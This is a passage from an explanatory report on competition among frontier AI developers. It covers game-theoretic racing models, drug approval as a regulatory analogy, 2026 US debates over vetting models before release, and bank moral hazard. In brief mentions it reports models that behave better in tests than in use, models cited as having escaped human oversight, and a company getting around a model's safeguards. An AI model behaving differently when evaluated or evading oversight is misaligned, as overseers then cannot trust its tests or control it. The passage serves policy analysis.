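The firm risks a loss of L for a gain of 1, while society risks a loss of D for a gain of 1 + C. Their decisions match when L = D/(1 + C). If D = 20 and C = 3, the right liability is 5, the figure in the first example. Charging the firm for the full harm of 20 would make it too cautious, because it receives only a quarter of the benefit. With a 10% chance that the system is unsafe, immediate release would be good for society, but a firm liable for the full 20 would hold back.

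The same formula aligns two firms' joint profit with social welfare, but it does not stop them racing. With L = 5 and k = 0.8, testing would be better for the public and for Alder and Birch jointly, yet both firms release without testing. A court would have to raise liability above about 6.3 to make testing the dominant strategy in that example. The extra liability does no harm when tests are perfect, but when they are imperfect it could also discourage worthwhile releases in the second period.

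The release time that maximises the firms' joint profit can also be wrong for society. Suppose D = 20 and C = 3 as before, but the law makes a firm pay only 3. Then Es is positive, and even a monopolist would release immediately, at an expected cost to society of 0.8. Competition does not cause that early release, so merging the firms would not prevent it. If liability is instead 5 and the benefit to consumers is 9, the public would gain from immediate release, but the firms would earn more jointly by delaying. Competition that led Alder and Birch to release immediately would then reduce their profits but benefit everyone else.

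Choi and colleagues think the two standards agree when the possible harm is very large and the two periods have similar weight, because welfare then also requires both firms to wait. For that case, they propose setting liability correctly and then reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity between systems, for example through public support for open-weight models. They also see a case for direct regulation, since governments may have little control over those two factors. Their model leaves out spending on safety, so Alder can test its system or release it but cannot make it safer.

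### More rivals

In other models, firms choose how careful to be. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), each developer decides once, at the start of a race to build transformative AI, how much safety to trade for speed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same basic set-up. Each developer has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a developer minds losing.

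If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower will do so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, the value it gets from letting the leader win. The highest safety level that keeps the leader in front is therefore s = Δ/e, capped at 1. A leader with a large lead can be fully careful, but if the two are level, the leader takes no precautions.

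Adding developers makes the race riskier because it narrows the capability gap between the top two. If n developers have capabilities spread at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/(n + 1). When enmity (e) is 1, meaning that developers consider losing as bad as disaster, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two developers and 83% with five. Less enmity reduces both figures. A wider spread of capabilities also reduces them, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

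*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Development is then faster, and AGI is more likely to prove disastrous.

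They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though they no longer expect to gain from reaching AGI and instead expect to lose. In an account of the work from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical number. Below it, more resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of the increase on safety, but above it they make AGI more dangerous. A tax on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms. Because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources constant as the number of firms grows, their result fits a world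 with a limited supply of chips and experts better than one in which each new firm brings its own.

Dafoe's point that close rivals matter more than numerous ones fits Armstrong and colleagues' model well, because only the gap between the first two developers affects the winner's choice. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the number of rivals itself matters. Because the two models differ on this, it is unclear whether adding a sixth, clearly weaker developer to today's market would make the leaders less careful.

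### A disaster that everyone shares

If a catastrophe would destroy every firm's profits, self-interest might be enough to slow them all down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when it would be enough. In the model, two firms continuously choose a development speed between 0 and 1, and each can see and respond to the other's choices. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

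Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is ahead of safety (here a rate over time, not the chance that a system is unsafe). There are then three possibilities:

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace together. The extra growth from racing is worth the risk even if both race.
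- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not. A firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did.

The two limits differ because a firm loses less by slowing down together with its rival than by slowing down alone. If both slow, each loses some growth but avoids the damage from its rival's growth, so its net loss depends on α − β. A firm that slows alone loses the full α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example that falls between them, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a leader who slows down until a constantly racing rival catches up earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing throughout.

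In the middle range, firms can maintain a safe pace if each threatens to race forever should the other speed up. Faster safety research, more patient firms and greater danger all make that pace easier to sustain. The effect of danger matches the finding of Choi and colleagues that very risky systems keep both firms waiting. These firms count only their own lost profits, so a company that also cared about the public would be easier to keep at a safe pace.

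*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It treats the race to AGI as a contest to pre-empt a rival, in which the loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff and cancels out. Suppose whoever finishes first has the same chance q of causing a catastrophe in which everyone loses X. Alder's expected loss is then qX whether it wins or steps aside and lets Birch win. Only the prize differs, so raising X doesn't make Alder stop.

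The argument is correct if Alder's restraint cannot change q. That is plausible for one of many developers, or for a firm sure that its rival will never slow down. The argument is wrong for two firms that respond to each other, because Alder's restraint may then lead Birch to slow down too, which may prevent the catastrophe. The firms that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, racing at a loss in a crowded market, are somewhere between these two cases. Much of the disagreement about whether fear of catastrophe restrains developers is therefore about how much one developer can affect the outcome.

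### What rivals know about each other

Openness has very different effects in these models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster. With two developers, capabilities spread between 0 and 1, and e = 1, each developer chooses safety of 1/2 if they know nothing about either capability. The chance of disaster is then 50%, compared with 67% if they know both capabilities.

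Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion by considering firms whose internal models stay hidden until deployment. A firm can then break an agreement and build a lead before its rival notices. If safety improves at half the top development speed, a firm that races secretly for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if rivals discover the racing soon enough. Outside evaluators who reported on internal models could shorten the delay before discovery.

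The results differ mostly because developers choose only once in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while firms choose repeatedly in Fudenberg and Koh's. When developers choose once, knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. When firms choose repeatedly, they can match a rival's restraint or its speed. Companies that release an AI model every few months look more like the repeated case, but the single choice may still apply if a company believes that the next AI model will settle the contest.

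Even with repeated choices, faster information does not always help. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm advances until it stops for good, and only further advances create danger. If each firm immediately sees the other stop, both stop by the point where the percentage gain in profit from going further equals the added risk. If the news arrives slowly enough, neither may ever stop, in which case disaster is certain.

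In the next version of the model, each firm is also unsure whether its rival is the kind of firm that would ever stop. With little trust, every stable outcome ends in disaster. With moderate trust, both firms may stop immediately or neither may. In that case, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm loses little by continuing until it sees its rival stop, so each waits for the other. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

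### How much of the speed comes from the contest?

A developer in a race has two reasons to go too fast: it wants to take the prize from its rivals, and it bears only part of the danger it creates. Gan (2026) tries to measure the two separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They get through this period in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The common rule also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

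The inputs are assumptions about a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on this research. He then sets the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it is not evidence that they do. The 69 months is a result of the model, but a strange one, because it requires labs to cut their research to 0.06% of computing power, close to a complete stop, while their total computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

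To compare the two forces, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule, the required reduction equals the monthly discount rate r, the cost of receiving money a month later. For N racing labs it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Each lab bears only one Nth of the danger from its own research, which turns r into Nr. The second term comes from the contest. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the figure under a common rule.

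The contest's share of the risk depends on what one removes first. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab instead first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, leaving only 39% of the gap due to the contest. The order matters because the forces reinforce each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any reward for speed as one that counts all of it.

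Averaged over the two orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, and the shared danger becomes the larger cause. The choice between policies therefore depends on a starting risk that nobody can measure. Someone who expects moderate danger should put more weight on making developers pay for harm, and someone who expects extreme danger should put more on weakening the contest.

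Gan also finds that labs race harder when there are more of them. Two labs spend 11% of their computing power on capability research, three spend 50%, and four spend the maximum of 95%. This assumes that the industry's total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab's share of that danger shrinks with each newcomer. If each lab instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed supply of computing power among labs, while Gan gives each newcomer its own. Both find that more rivals mean more risk, so the finding doesn't depend only on dividing a fixed supply.

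If every lab immediately published what it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This would require much more openness than letting rivals see how capable a model is, and Gan accepts that real releases fall short of it. Companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign competitors read what they publish.

In this model, labs earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, and each fixes its research share at the start. Both assumptions fit poorly with companies that depend on current sales and can react to a rival's launch within weeks. Adding revenue to the model could strengthen or weaken the race, because a lab with paying customers has income to support it while it waits but may lose those customers if it waits too long.

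Delay helps in Gan's model only because safety knowledge keeps growing. Without that learning, a slower takeoff means longer exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at a steady rate whatever the firms do, and in Choi and colleagues' model, firms use the waiting period to test. A developer that postponed a release for two months but moved its safety staff to another product would get little of the benefit that these models attribute to waiting.

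## What does drug approval show about the rush to market?

Drug companies also race to market. They spend years on a product before it earns anything, often have a rival working on nearly the same idea, and profit from reaching patients first. Yet they put new drugs through long trials that delay the first sale. Askell and colleagues attributed this to regulation, liability and market forces. Drugs are subject to approval regulation, which means a firm may sell a product only after a public authority has reviewed required tests and granted permission.

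### Why drug makers hurry

A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a company usually files before it tests the drug in people. Trials and review then use up much of the protected time. US law can restore up to five years, but the extended patent can't run more than 14 years past approval. Unless the law restores the lost time, a delay in approval removes sales from the end of the patent's life, when the drug is often selling best. If a drug would earn $1 billion in its last protected year, each day of delay costs the company about $2.7 million.

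Being first in a class of drugs also helps, because doctors get used to prescribing the first drug. But this advantage is far from decisive. Lipitor, the fifth statin (a type of cholesterol drug) on the US market, became the best-selling drug in the world.

AI developers don't face this kind of patent deadline, but a rival's next model can end their lead within months. A one-month delay uses up less than 1% of a drug's ten years of protection, but a quarter of the lead of an AI model that would have been the best on sale for four months. A review that a drug company could easily tolerate might therefore eliminate most of what an AI developer hoped to gain by being ahead, unless its rivals had to wait as well.

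### How approval changes the race

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as regulation that combines required testing with a veto. (The FDA is the US Food and Drug Administration.) Many rules include only one of these. For example, a government can require a company to report its test results but have no power to stop the sale.

A company first tests a promising molecule in animals. In Phase I, it gives the drug to people without the disease, mainly to look for toxic effects. In Phases II and III, it tests safety and effectiveness in patients. It then submits a huge dossier to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA can later demand more studies, change the label or take the drug off the market.

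The US built this system over decades, usually after a disaster. Under a 1906 law, the government could act only once a drug was on sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a drug. But a company could go ahead if the FDA did not object within a set period, normally 60 days.

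The sedative thalidomide then caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Few were born in the US, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to clear the drug. In the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works. It also ended clearance by default, under which a company could sell a drug unless the FDA objected in time. Since then, companies have carried the burden of proof, and doubt about a drug has counted against approval.

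An approval rule prevents Alder and Birch, the two firms in the model of Choi and colleagues, from releasing now. If both would otherwise rush even though they would profit more if both tested, the rule gives them that higher profit without requiring either to trust the other.

The same rule can also do harm. If the chance that a system is unsafe were 10% instead of 20%, compulsory testing would cost each firm a fifth of one period's profit from the whole market, and customers would wait for a product that was probably safe. In the example with imperfect tests and a small first-mover advantage, the firms were already too cautious, and an approval rule would require them to stay that way. Approval helps most when the risk is high and the tests are informative.

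The need for approval also changes what a company wants from its regulator. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make more money from their newest products than from older ones, partly because of patents. Even a very profitable company therefore depends on future approvals, and a good reputation at the FDA can make those faster and more likely. A company that hid a bad result for one drug would also risk the approval of its later drugs.

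Drug companies still compete to finish first, and some of that pressure shifts to the standard of evidence. In some areas of medicine, most or all new drugs now win approval on surrogate endpoints, which are early measures used in place of the outcomes patients care about. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, because waiting to see whether patients live longer would take years. Researchers still argue about whether faster approval justifies relying on these substitutes.

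Askell and colleagues worried that AI companies could escape strict rules by moving abroad. Drug regulation offers some reassurance. European countries long had easier standards than the US, which could have pushed the US to relax its own to keep its industry. Carpenter and Ezell report that Europe instead moved towards the American standard, and that many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. But a drug company that wants American customers needs American approval wherever it does its research. An AI rule would apply to sales in the same way, but it would have much less reach over a dangerous model that someone trains and uses abroad.

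### Vioxx and Celebrex

Two painkillers, Celebrex and Vioxx, show what drug approval can miss. Both block an enzyme called COX-2. Older painkillers such as naproxen also block a related enzyme that protects the stomach, so they can cause ulcers. The FDA approved Celebrex, from Searle and its partner Pfizer, in December 1998 and Merck's Vioxx in May 1999, after reviews of about six months each. The companies then began competing for the same patients.

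The trials before Vioxx was approved were too small and too short to reveal a moderate increase in heart attacks, which many older patients have anyway. In 2000 Bombardier and colleagues published a trial, paid for by Merck, that gave Vioxx or naproxen to 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of ulcers and similar problems, but 0.4% of the people taking it had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether that was right.

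The answer came four years later, from a trial testing whether Vioxx prevents bowel growths. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.78 on placebo, or about one extra event for every 140 people treated for a year. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, more than five years after approval. Vioxx had been bringing in about $2.5 billion a year. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion, about two years' sales, to settle most of the American lawsuits.

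Celebrex raised the same question, but the FDA kept it on sale with a stronger warning. In a trial that Solomon and colleagues published in 2005, 1.0% of patients on placebo had serious heart trouble or a stroke, compared with 2.3% on a high dose of Celebrex and 3.4% on a higher one. In 2016 Nissen and colleagues reported on about 24,000 patients and found moderate doses no worse for the heart than naproxen or ibuprofen, though most of the patients had stopped taking their assigned drug before the study ended.

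Neither company had much reason to run a large trial of heart risk early on. A bad result would have hurt its own drug first, while a good one would have helped a rival whose drug worked the same way. This resembles the correlated risk in Choi and colleagues' model, except that use of the drugs didn't quickly reveal the fault, because doctors cannot easily tell a heart attack caused by a painkiller from one that would have happened anyway.

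It is unclear how much competition contributed to this. Merck would have stood to lose billions from a bad result even if Celebrex had never existed. Rivalry more plausibly increased the harm through marketing. Both companies advertised heavily, and millions of people took the new drugs before anyone had established whether they harmed the heart. Many of those people had little risk of ulcers and could have taken an older drug.

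Both companies had to answer the FDA's questions to win approval before they could sell. The FDA had much less power over a question that became urgent after approval. Congress did not give it authority to order safety studies of drugs already on sale until 2007. Even then, answers were slow to come. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies (31%). A company already selling a drug has little to gain from a study that might find a problem with the drug.

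### Pressure on the regulator

When companies must wait for a regulator's approval, people who dislike the delay complain to the regulator. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to finish most standard reviews within 12 months, later 10, and reviews of priority drugs within six.

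In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that FDA approvals clustered in the weeks before a review deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

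These estimates were very imprecise because companies withdraw few drugs. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff wrote to the journal to dispute the data and said they could not reproduce the finding from the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected errors in their data but stood by their conclusion. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems.

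The bunching is well established. An effect on safety is likely, but its size is unknown, and the fivefold figure is not settled. Rushing may not explain the whole difference, because reviewers probably take longest over the most doubtful drugs, and those would cause more safety problems whenever the FDA approved them.

Economists have mostly worried about the opposite error. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without that year's amendments. Actual introductions fell from about 40 a year to about 16, while the prediction stayed close to the old level. He found little sign that the law had saved patients much money on useless drugs. Overall, he estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their spending on prescription drugs.

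Peltzman's critics doubted that a trend from the 1950s could show what the 1960s would have looked like without the 1962 law. Drug introductions had begun to fall before 1962, and companies may have used up the easier discoveries. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to deal with this by comparing the US with Britain, which had looser rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the US and about threefold in Britain. So something other than American law was reducing innovation in both countries, but the law seems to have made the US decline worse.

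Peltzman's low estimate of the 1962 amendments' benefits looks weaker now. The amendments also led the FDA to re-examine the drugs it had cleared since 1938, and by 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This figure counts products rather than prescriptions, so it doesn't overturn Peltzman's arithmetic by itself, but it does show that companies had successfully sold many ineffective drugs before 1962. Thalidomide shows another gap in his calculation, since avoiding one disaster can be worth more than years of slightly faster innovation.

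The most relevant of these studies for AI may be one of medical devices. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern compared the first high-risk device of each kind with the ones that followed it. The first took 7.2 months (34%) longer to get through FDA review, and Stern estimated that such a delay adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing the device to market. The device's technical novelty explained little of the difference. Review times fell substantially once the FDA had published objective guidelines for that kind of device, which suggests that reviewers were slow mainly because they had not yet decided what to ask for.

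Stern's result suggests that a regulator would be slowest to approve new kinds of AI product, where being first is probably most valuable. The delay would somewhat reduce the pressure to race, but it would also encourage companies to let someone else go first. It would be hardest on companies with little money. Stern found that small firms were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets.

### Where AI differs from a drug

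Carpenter and Ezell examine which of the conditions that make approval work for drugs also hold for frontier AI. They conclude that several do not hold yet, but they do not call approval for AI impossible.

Patients take the same drug that the company tested, but an AI model changes after release. Its developer updates it, and customers retrain it on their own data or connect it to tools that let it do new things. A regulator would have to decide which of these changes make a new product. If every update needed approval, reviews would be constant, but if none did, a developer could get approval for a low-risk model and then make it more capable. These changes also make it harder to pool evidence, which the FDA can do across thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

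A drug also has a defined use. The FDA approves it for a particular condition, and doctors, pharmacists and insurers stand between the company and the patient. This control is imperfect, since American doctors may prescribe a drug for other conditions. But no one has to prescribe a chatbot before people use it, and the same model may help with a tax return, a chemistry course and an attempted fraud. The company that builds the final product may also not be the one that trained the model, in which case it often knows less about the model than the developer does and is less able to test it.

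The person who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the harm, so a regulator can accept dangerous cancer drugs for dying patients, who may reasonably choose the risk. With AI, the person who gains from a model's hacking skill is rarely the person whose computer it breaks into. Antibiotics are a partial precedent in medicine, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. Drug approval has never handled that problem very well.

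Carpenter and Ezell see testing as one of the two greatest obstacles, along with enforcement. Drug regulators mostly know what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and there are standard measurements of liver damage and good estimates of its consequences. Trials also have large samples. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure, that limit is about one in 1,000.

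No such calculation works for the worst harms from AI. A developer learns very little from a million harmless conversations about what a skilled attacker could do, because attackers search for the one request that works. Developers do use red-teaming, which Carpenter and Ezell compare to the stress tests that regulators run on banks, but red-teamers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Unlike a drug molecule, a model may also behave better in a test than in use.

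Under the 1962 standard, the burden of proof would have fallen on the developers that could not rule out in 2025 that their models could help with biological weapons. They would have had to show in a trial that their extra safeguards worked before releasing the models. An AI regulator would have to either refuse many models on suspicion or accept much weaker evidence than the FDA does.

Unlike a drug that fails its trials and is never sold, an AI model can be dangerous without being released, because a thief can copy it and its developer's staff can use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come earlier, before a large training run or even before someone operates a large data centre. Events in 2026 made this more than a theoretical worry. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups cited models that had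 escaped human oversight and asked for mandatory independent examination before internal use as well as before release.

Approval is easier to enforce when there are few firms and they cannot work in secret. AI has an advantage over drugs here, because frontier training needs huge data centres that are hard to hide. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a possible basis for enforcement, though cheaper training methods could remove it. They also note that drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside statistics and pharmacology, and that lighter rules could teach regulators how to write better ones. But they admit that if regulators learn gradually, the first severe disaster may be hard to recover from.

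### How the comparison reached Washington

Politicians and researchers had talked loosely about an "FDA for AI" since at least 2023. In May 2026, soon after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the White House was reportedly considering whether to vet such models before the public could use them. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, publicly compared the idea to drug approval.

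The administration soon retreated from the comparison. It had a legal reason to do so, and may have had others. In a podcast episode that month, *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require vetting. Congress gave the FDA its veto by statute but has passed no similar law for AI.

On June 2 the president signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Officials had until the start of August to write a framework defining which models qualified.

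Ten days after the order, the government nonetheless used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may sell abroad, to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the US. Anthropic could not separate these users from the rest, so it shut the models down for everyone. Weeks later it brought Fable back with tighter safeguards. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it widely on July 9 after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that government approval had become the practice, regardless of what the order said.

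The framework did little to clear this up. The White House reviewed a draft with developers on August 4 and decided to keep it private. One of the few details to come out was that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

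Drug approval restrains a race because it applies to every firm, and each firm knows in advance what it must prove. The 2026 arrangement had neither property. An order that takes one company's model off the market sends its customers to a rival, which makes it more valuable to be the favoured company but doesn't reduce the reward for rushing. Companies also can't use a secret standard to guide their testing, and if Stern's finding about published guidelines carries over, secrecy makes reviews slower than necessary.

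### For and against a mandatory check

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, argues that the US should make vetting compulsory. The government already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology, he reasons, so it should check AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A voluntary scheme lets a developer walk away whenever it likes. (Cars are a poor example, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards.)

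Sexton's stronger argument comes from the Fable case. The government issued its order after another company found a way around Fable's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. Sexton thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government issued no such order against it. He concludes that the White House already has a veto in practice, and that a law would make its use more predictable. He wants blocks on models to be temporary and reversible where possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first.

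Sexton considers two kinds of examiner. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that now evaluates models. Its budget is $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. The other is a private auditor licensed by the government. Private auditors might be quicker and harder for a president to pressure, but the developers would pay them, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Sexton accepts that the FDA can take years to make a decision and that AI developers release models every few months.

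The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes drug-style vetting of AI. It expects the regulated companies to gain influence over the regulator, and politicians to use the power to deny approval against companies they dislike. It thinks this political misuse is a greater danger for AI than for drugs because people use AI to produce speech. It also calls the FDA's process deeply flawed and a bad model for such a fast-moving technology.

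But Cato likes the current White House process even less. The FDA must at least judge specific risks on technical grounds, under a law that Congress wrote and can oversee. Under the White House process, Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its models back, and no company knows what would make a model too dangerous to sell. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials may do.

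The two think tanks agree that Congress should replace the informal process with a statute, and they agree on much of what is wrong with that process. They disagree about whether the statute should give anyone the power to block a model's release. The answer depends largely on how good the tests are. If an examiner can reliably tell a dangerous model from a safe one, a veto prevents harm and delays release by a few weeks. Otherwise, the examiner's decisions will follow politics or habit, as Cato fears, and customers may trust an approved model more than they should. Based on the evidence that Carpenter and Ezell collected, testing in 2024 was closer to unreliable than reliable, which is a good argument for giving CAISI more money whatever one thinks of the veto.

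### Where the proposals stand

Congress has not passed any of this. In September, senators discussed a duty of care that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

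The proposals have since become stronger. On December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval because a developer would need permission before each release of an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the checking.

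The revised FRONTIER Act also uses independent verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, a developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026). That maximum is about half a percent of OpenAI's daily revenue. Sexton complained that the July version did not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reached the public.

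The draft SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the drug model, in ways that answer some of Carpenter and Ezell's objections. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve, and developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI.

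SAFE is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, though just a single Republican backs it. Londono (2026) pointed out after the November elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, that the president prefers light regulation and can veto any bill that passes. For now, an American developer needs no licence to release a frontier model, although it would be unwise to assume that the government will allow a release.

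## What does banking show about competition and shared losses?

Banking is a closer comparison than drugs for the worst AI accidents, because a failed bank can harm people who have never dealt with it, while a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Economists have also debated for decades whether competition makes banks reckless, and they have far more data on banks than anyone has on AI developers.

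### How a bank's losses reach other people

Banks lend mostly other people's money. Suppose a bank's owners put in $5, depositors put in $95, and the bank lends all $100 to a venture that is equally likely to gain $10 or lose $30. If the venture succeeds, the owners make $10 (ignoring interest). If it fails, they lose only their $5, because limited liability protects shareholders from losing more than they invested, and someone else has to cover the other $25. On average, the owners gain $2.50 even though the venture loses $10.

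Depositors who feared such a loss would withdraw their money or demand more interest. Deposit insurance removes most of their fear. In the US, a federal agency guarantees up to $250,000 for each depositor at each bank. The guarantee prevents panics, but an insured depositor has little reason to care what the bank does with the money. The bank can then take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. An insurer could counter this by charging each bank according to its risk, but it usually learns the true risk too late.

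Lenders may expect a rescue even where no insurance exists. In *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000) suggest that every country in effect insures bank deposits, even if some don't know it yet. They put the losses from the American savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of mortgage lenders failed, at $180 billion, or 3.2% of GDP. Elsewhere, bank crises have cost governments as much as 40% of GDP.

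Trouble also spreads from one bank to another, which economists call contagion. Banks lend to each other, and a bank forced to sell assets quickly pushes down the price of the same assets held by its rivals. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a fund that held its debt could no longer repay investors in full. Within weeks, investors pulled hundreds of billions of dollars out of similar funds.

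The damage was so great partly because many banks had made the same bet on American house prices. Systemic risk is the danger that failures will bring down much of the financial system, not just one bank. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too Many to Fail*, showed why banks might choose to share a risk. If one bank fails, the government can let a healthy one buy it, but if most banks fail together, there is no healthy buyer and the government has to rescue them. A failing bank is therefore more likely to be rescued if it took the same risks as the others.

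### Franchise value

Banks don't gamble all the time, because a bank that fails loses its licence and every profit it would have made later. The present value of those future profits is its franchise value, also called charter value. A bank that cares only about money will be prudent as long as

extra profit from the gamble < chance of failure × franchise value.

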